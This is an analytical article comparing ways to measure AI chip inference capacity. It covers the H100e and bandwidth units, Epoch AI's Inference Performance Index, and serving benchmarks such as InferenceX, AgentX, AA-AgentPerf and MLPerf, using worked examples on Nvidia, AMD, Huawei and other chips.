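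A busy service can easily be on the H100e's side of that line. In decode with DeepSeek's models, an H20 produced about 0.36 times as much output as an H800. Bandwidth-equivalents overrate the H20 on this work by a factor of 3.3, while the H100e underrates it by a factor of 2.4.

A bandwidth count also misses most other differences between inference chips. It counts the GB200 and GB300 the same, for example, despite the GB300's measured lead of up to 2.83 times. Epoch AI's series doesn't include chips from Groq and Cerebras, which have no HBM.

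### Reporting more than one number

Since each unit is right at one extreme, an analyst can report both. The Institute for Progress (IFP) did so in December 2025, when it compared the older H200 with the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. Per dollar, the H200 offered 70% of the B300's 8-bit operations per second and about the same memory bandwidth. The IFP used operations mainly to compare the chips for training and bandwidth to compare them for inference, so readers could see that the H200 was a better buy for inference than for training.

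The IFP's more detailed analysis found near parity between the two generations for many inference workloads, but an advantage of up to five times for Blackwell on the workloads that suit it best, partly because Blackwell chips can work in larger and faster networks. The second figure, equal bandwidth per dollar, therefore matches only the low end of Blackwell's advantage and can mislead for other workloads.

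Memory capacity is an obvious candidate for a third number. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the amount of arithmetic AI agents need, relative to bandwidth and to memory capacity, varies substantially with the model and with the task, such as chatting or operating a computer. Comparing capacities would have given some hint of the sixfold gap between a single H200 and a single H100 running Llama 3 70B.

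Fleet totals hide differences between chips. Suppose a company owns 100 H20s, each worth 0.15 H100e and 1.19 bandwidth-equivalents, and 100 imaginary chips with those two figures swapped. By either measure, the fleet looks like 134 H100s. But if every chip runs the same job at the H100's ridge point of 591 operations per byte, arithmetic limits the H20s and bandwidth limits the others, so each chip does the work of 0.15 of an H100 and the whole fleet does the work of only 30. The fleet would do much better with prefill on the imaginary chips and decode on the H20s, but the two totals don't show that it needs this arrangement. Where the data allow, a table of chip types and quantities is therefore more useful than any set of totals.

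Policymakers also have reason to want a single number. ChinaTalk describes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, proposing to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, taking memory and network bandwidth into account. If China had 5% of America's arithmetic capacity and 15% of its bandwidth, officials would need a rule to decide whether China was over the cap.

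### How the B30A comparison combines the two

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) contains one such rule, although it doesn't present the rule as a general measure. The report concerned the B30A, a chip Nvidia was reportedly designing for China. A B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would have one die and four stacks, so IFP assumed it would have half the B300's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

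The IFP then asked how much more a Chinese lab would pay for a training cluster that matched a B300 cluster on both. The lab would need twice as many chips. An eight-chip B30A server would cost an estimated 55% as much as its B300 counterpart, so the servers would cost 1.1 times as much in total. Networking costs would double with the number of chips. Energy costs would fall to about 0.83 of the original, because a B300 server was assumed to draw 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. The IFP weighted these by the typical shares of servers, networking and energy in the cost of a large cluster:

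$$0.71 \times 1.1 + 0.19 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 0.83 \approx 1.24$$

The premium of about 24% is a high-level estimate that depends on reported prices and on power figures borrowed from the H20 and H200. It doesn't depend on how much weight bandwidth gets relative to arithmetic, because the B30A has exactly half of each. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't test which weighting is right.

For a less balanced chip, the requirement to match both specifications does imply a weighting. The number of chips needed to replace one reference chip is

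$$\max\left(\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{P},\; \frac{\beta_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\right)$$

so all the weight falls on whichever specification is scarcer. Replacing an H100 takes 6.7 H20s to match its arithmetic and 0.84 to match its bandwidth. The rule requires 6.7, which makes an H20 worth 0.15 of an H100, exactly its H100e rating. A measure that formally includes bandwidth can therefore give the H20 no credit at all for its fast memory. The rule suits a buyer who must be ready for every kind of work, but it undervalues a chip bought for decode.

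Elsewhere the same report compares chips by processing performance alone. It calls the B30A more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, although it lists the B30A's expected bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second, the same as the H20's. The performance ratio would be about eight at 8 bits, but it is higher in the report because the report counts the B30A's 4-bit arithmetic. The report's production totals use the same method, counting a B300 as 3.8 H100s, whereas it would count as 2.4 by bandwidth.

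### A separate model for each kind of chip

Shafiq and Biewer, whose article on tracking compute supplied the typical utilisation figures for training, favour abandoning the search for a common unit. They argue that operations per second and HBM bandwidth worked as measures of progress while nearly all AI chips were GPUs or similar chips, because their specifications and useful performance tended to rise together. As designs diverge, each has its own bottleneck. Cerebras is limited partly by how many wafer-sized processors the manufacturer TSMC can connect, Groq by how much SRAM fits on a chip, and GPUs by how much of their peak speed the software can reach.

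They propose keeping a profile of each class of chip that records what currently limits that class at three levels: the chip's design, the processes for designing and manufacturing it, and its deployment in data centres. Analysts would then track the work on each bottleneck and model how removing it would affect that class. The second level matters because AI may make specialised chips much cheaper to design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU.

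Their weakest argument against operations per second is that the operations of a chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI are a different unit of work, because the chip works with tensor contractions, which are more general than the matrix multiplications of a GPU. But a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions. The advantage they describe is that the chip does more of these for each piece of data it moves, and the roofline already accounts for that difference in arithmetic intensity.

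The larger argument is sound for forecasting. A trend line fitted to GPUs can't predict what happens when a different design becomes cheap, but a model of that design's bottleneck might. The benefit is mostly in the future, though, because Shafiq and Biewer expect GPU-type designs to remain dominant until 2028, and extrapolating from them may not cause large errors before then. They also haven't published a detailed method, so we can't check how much accuracy the profiles would add.

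The profiles can't be added together. Separate models of GPUs, Groq's chips and Cerebras' wafers can't show whether China has a tenth or a fifth of America's capacity. In the discussion under the article, a reader asked who would benefit from such a broad evaluation, and warned that covering the whole computing industry in both breadth and depth would quickly exhaust a small team. The reply was that the ideas were still being worked out.

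A rival proposal from the same discussion takes the opposite approach and seeks one measure for every kind of hardware. It would count how much uncertainty about the output a computation removes, in bits per second. An operation whose result is known in advance, such as multiplying by a known zero, would count for nothing. Because this depends on the data, Shafiq and Biewer's side asked how it could rate a chip independently of its workload. The answer was that the hardware has a maximum rate, its channel capacity, which could go on a specification sheet. But channel capacity is another theoretical peak, and by itself it would be no better than the H100e at showing whether the memory can keep the arithmetic units busy.

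Another reader raised the issue of operators' unused capacity. If well-optimised work uses at best half of a chip's peak speed, someone could run undeclared work on much of the rest. The reader gave this as a further reason to track utilisation, but it is also a reason to keep counting peak capacity, since a measure of achieved output alone would not show the unused capacity.

Different chips can have separate performance models and still be added into a comparable total if those models give their results in the same unit. An analyst could estimate each chip's performance from its own bottlenecks, then express it as the number of users or tokens per second the chip supports for one stated workload. Those figures can be added across a fleet in which each chip serves requests by itself, and even a chip without HBM gets a meaningful score. The total would hold only for that workload, because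 its AI model, context length and speed would determine how much operations and bytes each count, which a fixed exchange rate between the two can't adjust for.

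## Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI began scoring chips by how much of one particular inference job they could handle. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the score, called the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Nine days later, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined the index with sales data to estimate how fast the world's inference capacity is growing.

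The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at the same time. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the score depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and support for low-precision number formats.

An IPI score is calculated rather than measured, so the index can cover chips that have no public benchmark results. In the comparisons below, the H200's score is set to 1.

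### The agent workload

An AI agent works through a task in many small steps. A coding agent might read a file, run a test, look at the error message and edit the file, sending the model a separate request each time. In the index's workload, each request has about 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens.

Old text makes up 99.6% of the tokens in such a request. The median in SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents is similar, at 99.2%, although the request's context is almost twice as long as the median in those recordings. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), who introduced a benchmark based on the recordings, say that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial services. If they are right, this kind of workload is a sensible choice for an index that has to pick one.

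To serve the request with Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model from the earlier serving calculation, a server first needs room for the cache. At 35,136 bytes per token, 262,000 tokens take up 9.2 gigabytes. Older attention designs need far more. The same context in Llama 3 70B takes up 86 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than an H100's entire memory.

The server then processes any new input, such as the output of a test. Without a cache, an H200 running at its peak 8-bit speed would need about 52 seconds of arithmetic to reprocess the whole context. With the cache, it needs about half a second for 1,000 new tokens. The server reads the cache only about once for all of them, which takes 2 milliseconds, so this step is still strongly compute-bound.

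Memory bandwidth limits how fast the answer is generated. For 1,000 output tokens, the cache reads total 9.2 terabytes per request, which takes 1.9 seconds at an H200's full bandwidth, while the arithmetic takes 1.2 seconds.

The iXBT article doesn't divide the 1,000 new tokens into input and output, though real agents process some of each. A GB300 would handle the tokens about 2.6 times as fast as an H200 if they were all input, mainly because of its faster arithmetic, and 1.7 times as fast if they were all output, which is the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths.

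The long context also limits how much bandwidth large batches can save. With 8,000 tokens of context, reading the caches of about 1,800 users takes as long as reading all of Kimi K2.6's weights once. With 262,000 tokens, 54 users are enough, and each additional user adds 9.2 gigabytes of cache that the server has to store and then read at every step.

### Why a GB300 scores eight times an H200

According to the iXBT article, the index rates a GB300 at 8 times the inference capacity of an H200. It rates a VR200, the chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, at about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, which works out to about 18 times that of an H200.

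| | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best arithmetic speed with 4-bit weights, trillion operations/s | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |
| Memory, GB | 141 | 288 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Link speed per chip, GB/s | 450 | 900 | 2.0 |
| Chips linked at that speed | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| IPI, with the H200 at 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Counting bandwidth instead of operations would have lowered the GB300 from 2.5 H200s to 1.7. The index raises it to 8, so it can't be based on bandwidth alone. It is probably a coincidence that the ratio of 4-bit speeds is also close to 8. With so much context, most of the arithmetic is attention, which servers usually run in 8 or 16 bits, and 4-bit arithmetic speeds up only the small part that involves the weights.

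The links probably explain more, because a GB300 rack can spread one copy of the weights over 72 chips instead of eight. For Kimi K2.6, with about 500 gigabytes of weights, each H200 in an eight-chip server has 78.5 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 8.5 requests. Each GB300 has 281 gigabytes left, enough for 30.5. A GB300 can therefore hold 3.6 times as many requests as an H200, with only twice the memory.

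This ratio depends strongly on the model. The next table repeats the calculation for models of other sizes, with one copy of the weights per H200 server and one per GB300 rack. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take about 1,400 gigabytes in 4-bit format and therefore need two H200 servers.

| Weights | Example | Left per H200 | Left per GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
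| 70 GB | Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 132 GB | 287 GB | 2.2 |
| 500 GB | Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 79 GB | 281 GB | 3.6 |
| 800 GB | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly 4-bit | 41 GB | 277 GB | 6.8 |
| 1,000 GB | a trillion weights, 8-bit | 16 GB | 274 GB | 17 |
| 1,400 GB | Kimi K3, 4-bit, on 16 H200s | 54 GB | 269 GB | 5.0 |

The ratio passes 8 at about 850 gigabytes of weights. It keeps rising until the model no longer fits on one H200 server, then drops because the second server adds 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Context length doesn't affect the ratio, because a longer context reduces the number of requests on both chips by the same factor. An index of this kind therefore depends heavily on the assumed model size, and a score of 8 is well within the range that plausible models would give. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, a GB300's lead would shrink to roughly its H100e rating.

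The VR200's score also rises less than its arithmetic speed. NVIDIA expects the Vera Rubin platform to reach 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about 3.3 times the GB300's 15 quadrillion, but its index score is 2.2 times the GB300's. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was larger partly because it included two one-time changes, the introduction of 4-bit arithmetic and of 72-chip racks.

The index's totals for the world's chips are consistent with the GB300's score. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world total by IPI but only 50% by peak arithmetic. They therefore had about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100e as all other chips (73/27, since each group had half the arithmetic). The GB300 has 3.2 times as much per H100e as the H200 (8 times the inference capacity divided by 2.5 times the peak arithmetic).

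### The H20 and chips from other makers

The two ratios in the iXBT article cover only three Nvidia chips. For other chips, we can use specifications to estimate roughly how they would compare on a similar workload. The next table again uses Kimi K2.6 and the H200 as the reference. It assumes that H20s work in groups of eight, Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v7 in groups of 64, and Huawei's Ascend 910C in a system of 384. The H100e values match Epoch AI's sales data for the chips listed there.

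| Chip | H100e | Bandwidth relative to the H200 | Requests that fit, relative to the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (96 GB) | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Trainium2 (96 GB) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v7 (192 GB) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GB300 (288 GB) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

These are not IPI scores, and they omit most of what slows a real server, but they suggest that the index would rate the H20 lower than a bandwidth count does. The chip has little memory left after loading its share of the weights, and its links join only eight chips. It also has too little compute for Kimi K2.6's attention. The model has 64 attention heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, so its attention performs about 242 operations per byte of cache. That is below the ridge points of the H200 and GB300 but more than three times the H20's 74. At 262,000 tokens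 of context, an H20 would generate text at only about a quarter of an H200's speed, compared with 83% if bandwidth were the only limit.

With grouped-query attention, the H20 would recover most of that difference. The index's rating of China's large stock of H20s therefore depends on the reference model's attention design as well as its size. Even a rating of a quarter of an H200 would be above the H20's H100e rating.

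The links between chips can greatly affect how many requests an Ascend 910C has room for. In an ordinary eight-chip server, each 910C would have room for 0.83 times as many requests as an H200, half as many as in the 384-chip system. A per-chip score therefore depends on which arrangement is assumed. Even in the larger system, bandwidth would keep a 910C from serving all the extra requests at an H200's speed.

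Comparing two new AMD chips nearly isolates the effect of memory size. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that the MI450X and MI455X have the same core computing capabilities, links and bandwidth (23.3 terabytes per second), but 288 and 432 gigabytes of memory, respectively. Their H100e ratings must therefore be equal, although the MI455X would rate about 50% higher by the number of requests that fit in memory.

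### The test on Kimi K3

Epoch AI compared the index's model with actual results for Kimi K3. According to the iXBT article, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled value.

An error of that size is unsurprising for a calculation based on specifications. Emberson and Sevilla's theoretical model overestimated benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 by a factor of five on average before they corrected it. Number formats may account for part of the gap on Kimi K3. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, reports that Kimi K3 stores its weights in 4 bits but uses 8 bits for activations, the numbers that the weights multiply. A GB300 can't use its full 4-bit arithmetic speed on such a model, so a calculation that assumed it could would be too high.

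As with utilisation and the H100e, a shortfall that all chips share equally cancels out of comparisons. If the GB300 and the H200 both reached half their modelled throughput, the GB300 would still be worth 8 H200s. If the GB300 reached half but the H200 reached 70%, because engineers have had longer to tune its software, the GB300 would be worth only 5.7. It would be worth 13 if the H200 reached 30%. A result for the GB300 alone can't show which of these cases is true.

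Public measurements of the H200 on Kimi K3 are hard to reconcile with the index. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 11,814 tokens per second per chip for a GB300 rack at an interactivity of 107 tokens per second, and 70 for the H200. The ratio is 169, compared with 8 in the index. If the index's ratio applied to this model and the GB300 reached half its modelled throughput, the H200 would have reached only about 2% of its own.

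This does not show that the index is wrong by a factor of 20. The H200's figure is 70 at all three speeds that SemiAnalysis lists, so it probably comes from a single run. The model is also too large for one H200 server. Two servers would have enough memory, but they would have to exchange data over a much slower network at almost every layer, and few operators have much reason to tune software for that setup.

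The same source allows a rough check on the role of model size. AMD's MI355X has the same memory and bandwidth as a GB300 but works in groups of eight. On the Kimi K2.5 family, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* gives it 1.4 times the H200's throughput per chip at 48 tokens per second per user, and 1.7 times at 32. On Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis gives it 133 times the H200's throughput at 54 tokens per second. The requests may also have differed, so model size may not explain all of the change. But the ratio rose from less than 2 to more than 100 with the same two chips at similar speeds, so no single score for an H200 can be right in both cases.

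### Unequal software

The index leaves out the maturity of each chip's software, as the iXBT article notes. It also leaves out how efficiently particular models run.

For AMD's MI325X, the omission probably matters a great deal. The chip has more memory than the H200, higher bandwidth and faster 8-bit arithmetic, so a calculation from those specifications would normally rank it higher. But in SemiAnalysis's tests on the Kimi K2.5 family, an H200 produced 1,059 tokens per second and an MI325X produced 457, both at 24 tokens per second per user. At 31 tokens per second per user, the H200's lead grew from 2.3 times to 2.6 times. The links between AMD's chips may account for some of the gap, but immature software probably accounts for much of it.

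Software can also improve quickly. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reported that software changes alone raised the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 to 2.7 times its level six months earlier. A gain of that size on Kimi K3 would more than close the gap between the GB300's measured and modelled throughput, unless factors other than software put some of the modelled speed out of reach.

This is a reason to leave software out of the index. Someone estimating what a stock of chips could do over several years may not want the total to nearly triple because of an update, especially when competitors might soon make similar gains. But the omission is a serious flaw when estimating how many users a company can serve this month. The index probably overstates the performance of new chips shortly after launch, and it could overstate that of chips with small developer communities for much longer.

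How much to trust a chip's score should therefore depend on how many customers work on its software. Nearly every major serving project works on software for Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon tune their chips for a smaller set of models, often their own or a close partner's, and public benchmarks may be a poor measure of how well they do it. An IPI score for a Huawei chip is best treated as an upper limit until the chip has been measured on the same workload.

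### Speed targets and shorter requests

A count of simultaneous requests needs some rule about how fast each user's answer must arrive. Without one, a chip could score well by filling its memory with users and serving them all very slowly. A chip that reads its entire memory at each step can produce at most

$$\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{memory size}}$$

tokens per second for each user, leaving aside speculative decoding. For a GB300 that is 28 tokens per second, and for an H200 it is 34. At a target of 50 tokens per second, a GB300 has time to read only 160 of its 288 gigabytes per step, so the rest can't hold the caches of users who are currently receiving an answer. In the Kimi K2.6 example, a GB300 could then serve about 17 requests and an H200 about 6. The ratio falls from 3.6 to 2.7.

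The two AMD chips show the same effect. An MI455X can read all its memory 54 times per second and an MI450X 81 times. With a target below 54 tokens per second, the MI455X can serve about 50% more users than the MI450X. Above 81, its extra memory adds no active users. That memory would still be useful for agents, which spend part of their time waiting for tools. The server could keep their caches in HBM during the wait instead of moving them to slower memory and back.

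Published measurements tend to show new racks furthest ahead when answers have to be fast, although bandwidth alone would narrow the GB300's lead as the speed target rises. At those speeds, fixed delays and slow links take up a larger share of each step, and older servers have less time left for them.

Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, under one of the benchmark's sets of speed requirements. A GB300 uses more power than an H200, so the lead per chip must be even larger. For the next generation, ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports Nvidia's preliminary claim that VR200 racks deliver more than ten times the throughput per watt of GB300 racks on Kimi K3 at the same response speed. For that to match the index's ratio of 2.2 per chip, a VR200 would have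 to use less than a quarter of a GB300's power, which is implausible.

Both figures come from the company selling the chips, which can choose the speed at which its new product looks best, so they don't show that the index is too low for typical use. However, they show that the VR200's advantage varies too widely for a single ratio to describe, and that it could be several times larger for a service that promises very fast answers from a very large model.

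Shorter requests would change the scores differently. The agents in AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark Nvidia cites, send requests of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens. The mean is about 27,000, a tenth of the index's context. Many chats are shorter still and consist mostly of new text. The next table compares three kinds of request on Kimi K2.6, using each chip's theoretical time for arithmetic and cache reads. It leaves out weight reads, which users share, and traffic between chips.

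| Request | H20 | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 cached tokens, 1,000 output tokens | 0.25 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 262,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens | 0.15 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 8,000 new input tokens, 1,000 output tokens | 0.16 | 1 | 4.3 |

For short requests with new text, the H20 drops almost to its H100e rating. The GB300 gains, because most of the arithmetic involves the weights and can run in 4 bits. If a model needed 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300's lead on these requests would fall to about 2.3, slightly below its H100e rating.

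The three chips rank in the same order in every row, so the index is fairly reliable for deciding which of Nvidia's generations has more capacity, but much less reliable for deciding how much more. Rankings are less stable between chips with different strengths. The 910C, for example, overtakes the H200 when the model is large, the context is long and users tolerate slow answers, but falls behind again if any of these conditions changes enough. An operator who knows the model and the speed target would do better to calculate or measure capacity for that case directly.

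## Measured serving benchmarks

A measurement captures the software delays, the traffic between chips and the uneven use of experts that a calculation like the IPI has to estimate or leave out. A chip's throughput depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive, so testers run the same chip at many response speeds and plot the results as a curve instead of reporting a single score.

### Why the results form a curve

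SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* gives a typical example from May 2026. It tests AMD's MI355X chip running Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights. Each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Users at once | Chips sharing the weights | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 75 | 1,268 | $0.32 |
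| 16 | 2 | 47 | 3,176 | $0.13 |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 4,347 | $0.09 |
| 128 | 4 | 18 | 5,020 | $0.08 |
| 256 | 4 | 12 | 6,409 | $0.06 |

The throughput per chip includes input tokens, which make up about eight-ninths of the total. Going from two to 64 users per chip raises throughput fivefold, because each read of the weights serves more users, but each answer arrives at less than a sixth of the speed. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) compare this to the choice between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, though the bus spreads its cost over dozens of passengers.

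The curve can be much steeper. In another SemiAnalysis example, raising interactivity from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second per chip to about 200.

To draw the curve, testers try many batch sizes and many ways of splitting the model. They discard every run that another run beats on both speed and throughput, and connect the rest to form a line called a Pareto frontier. On the open model GLM-5, for example, a GB300 rack processed 240 tokens per second per chip at 154 tokens per second per user. A B200 server running the specialised engine TileRT processed 160 tokens per second per chip, but its one user received 340 tokens per second. Neither result is better on both measures, so the better system depends on the speed a service has promised.

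Which of two chips ranks higher can depend on how many users they serve at once. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the H200 can compete with the newer B200 and MI355X on throughput per dollar when it serves few users, but falls far behind at high throughput because it runs out of memory. The advantage of Nvidia's GB200 rack over ordinary B200 servers also disappeared at very high interactivity.

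A curve of speed against throughput still leaves out the wait for the first token. One change to the serving software SGLang stopped prefill work from repeatedly delaying decode. This raised output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### Throughput, cost and power at a fixed speed

Most comparisons fix an interactivity $v$ and read off $T(v)$, the highest throughput per chip at that speed. The two other common metrics follow from it:

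$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{10^6 \times \text{cost of one chip per hour}}{3600 \times T(v)}$$

$$\text{tokens per second per megawatt} = \frac{10^6 \times T(v)}{\text{watts per chip}}$$

SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning an MI355X at $1.48 an hour. At 6,409 tokens per second, a million tokens therefore cost about six cents. That figure applies only if the chip stays this busy around the clock, so an operator whose chips are idle half the time pays twice as much per token.

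SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists hourly ownership costs of $1.17 for an H100, $1.22 for an H200 and $2.31 for a GB300. A GB300 therefore has to process at least 1.9 times as many tokens per hour as an H200 to be cheaper per token. These costs are estimates for very large buyers, and companies that rent chips would pay different prices.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, point out that a watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per megawatt measures tokens per unit of energy. At its rated power of 1,400 watts, the MI355X in the last row of the table processes 4.6 tokens per joule, or 4.6 million tokens per second per megawatt. The result depends on whether the analyst uses the chip's rated power, its measured draw or its share of the whole data centre's power, which can differ by a factor of two or more.

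### InferenceX and its AgentX workload

SemiAnalysis launched the InferenceX benchmark in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. One-time tests soon go out of date because serving software changes often, so SemiAnalysis initially ran the benchmark every night. It now reruns a test whenever the software or hardware setup changes.

The original workload had three request shapes: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out for chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarising. The text was random, which kept servers from reusing caches. SemiAnalysis asked vendors to submit settings close to those in their public documentation, and anyone can look up the log behind each result.

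Small details of the test rules still mattered. Nvidia's DeepSeek submission included a warm-up phase before the timed run, which AMD hadn't realised was allowed. All sides then agreed to ban warm-up and make the test up to five times longer, so that slow starts would affect the average less.

AgentX, released in August 2026, uses recorded sessions instead of the random requests. SemiAnalysis employees sent their Claude Code and Codex traffic through a proxy that recorded more than 8,000 sessions, and the first version of the benchmark uses 393 of them. The median request has about 140,000 input tokens and produces 444 output tokens, with a 3.84-second pause before the next request. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent launches helper agents that work on parts of the task in parallel.

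To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaces each session's text with synthetic code in blocks of 64 tokens. Requests that began with the same text still begin with the same synthetic code, so a server can reuse its cache as it could have in the original session. Each replay starts with a unique marker so that it can't use another replay's cache.

Synthetic text distorts tests of speculative decoding, because a draft model may guess it unusually well or badly. SemiAnalysis therefore measures how many of the draft model's guesses each model accepts on realistic coding text, then forces the server to accept the same number on average in the test.

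The tester sets how many sessions are active at once and keeps their recorded pauses. Sessions begin partway through, with much of their context already cached. Vendors may move old caches to ordinary memory but not yet to disk.

AgentX results reflect memory size much more than single-turn tests do. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300s and on eight B200s. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the eight B300s had room for nearly twice as much cache, about 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This matches the earlier formula for memory left after loading the weights. The weights take up roughly 800 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,500 gigabytes on eight B300s and 740 on eight B200s. The B300s served 384 sessions with 91% of the input already cached in HBM. The B200s had only 73% cached there with 196 sessions, and they had to fetch nearly 20% from ordinary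 memory.

Long sessions can also make the request-routing software the bottleneck. On the open model MiniMax M3, B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than Nvidia's more expensive racks, partly because the router's work grew with the number and length of stored conversations.

The recordings all come from one chip-analysis company, whose use of agents may not be typical. SemiAnalysis argues that they are still fairly representative because a large part of the world's coding traffic goes through Claude Code. That argument is reasonable for coding, but it hardly applies to voice assistants or short chats.

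SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists Nvidia chips from the A100 to the Vera Rubin rack, three AMD chips, Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Not every chip has results for every model.

### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services, released a different kind of agent benchmark in June 2026. It fixes the service level, then counts how many agents a system can serve at once (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The agents fix problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns. Artificial Analysis keeps the test set private so that vendors can't tune for it, but gives them a representative sample for checking their settings.

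For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the easiest level requires at least 75% of requests to receive 20 or more tokens per second and 95% to receive their first token within 10 seconds. The other two levels require 60 and 180 tokens per second, with the first token arriving within 5 and 3 seconds. The tester doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the highest number that still passes. Vendors may use stored caches, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode, as long as the answers stay accurate.

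The main metric is agents per megawatt. Nvidia reports that the GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. It also reports a larger gap at 30 tokens per second per agent. The next table compares these results with the chips' specifications and IPI scores.

| | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24 |
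| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| IPI, with the H200 at 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Per chip, the GB300's measured lead over the H200 is 16 times as large as the H100e ratio and five times as large as the index's ratio. Part of the difference comes from tuning, because Nvidia supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis built those for the H200 and the MI355X itself. Artificial Analysis warns that these two chips may have more room to improve. Even if better settings doubled the H200's result, a GB300 would still serve about 20 times as many agents.

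NVIDIA lists the speed levels as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second instead of 20, 60 and 180, so ratios from the two sources may refer to different speeds.

Artificial Analysis measures the power drawn by the processor and its HBM under load, but not by CPUs, networking or cooling. NVIDIA's two sets of figures imply a draw of about 940 watts per GB300 and 540 per H200. Because the measurements exclude that other equipment, the figures can't directly show how many agents a data centre of a given size could serve.

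### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is the industry's longest-running shared test. People from competing companies design its tests together through MLCommons, the consortium that runs it. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* credits people from Nvidia and the smaller company Krai with a new text-to-video test, and people from Dell and AMD with an image-recognition test.

MLPerf uses a few fixed scenarios instead of a full curve. In the offline scenario, a system has all its requests from the start and can process them in any order. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on delay. The interactive scenario has stricter limits. Version 6.0 added an interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 and a test on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B (MLCommons, 2026).

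NVIDIA reports 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, which limits delay. The trade site StorageReview says both results come from four linked GB300 racks with 288 chips in all. That makes about 8,700 tokens per second per chip offline and 5,400 in the server scenario, so meeting the delay limits reduces throughput by 38%. NVIDIA's interactive result is only 251,000 tokens per second, but it may come from a smaller system, so it can't safely be compared with the other two. On GPT-OSS 120B, NVIDIA's server result is about 5% higher than its offline result. Delay limits can't make a chip faster, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

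Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter and how many chips to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios in version 6.0, and that their results are only partly comparable. MLPerf is therefore better for checking a vendor's claim about one system than for ranking several systems. MLCommons is developing MLPerf Endpoints, which would test a complete service.

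### The same chip, three months later

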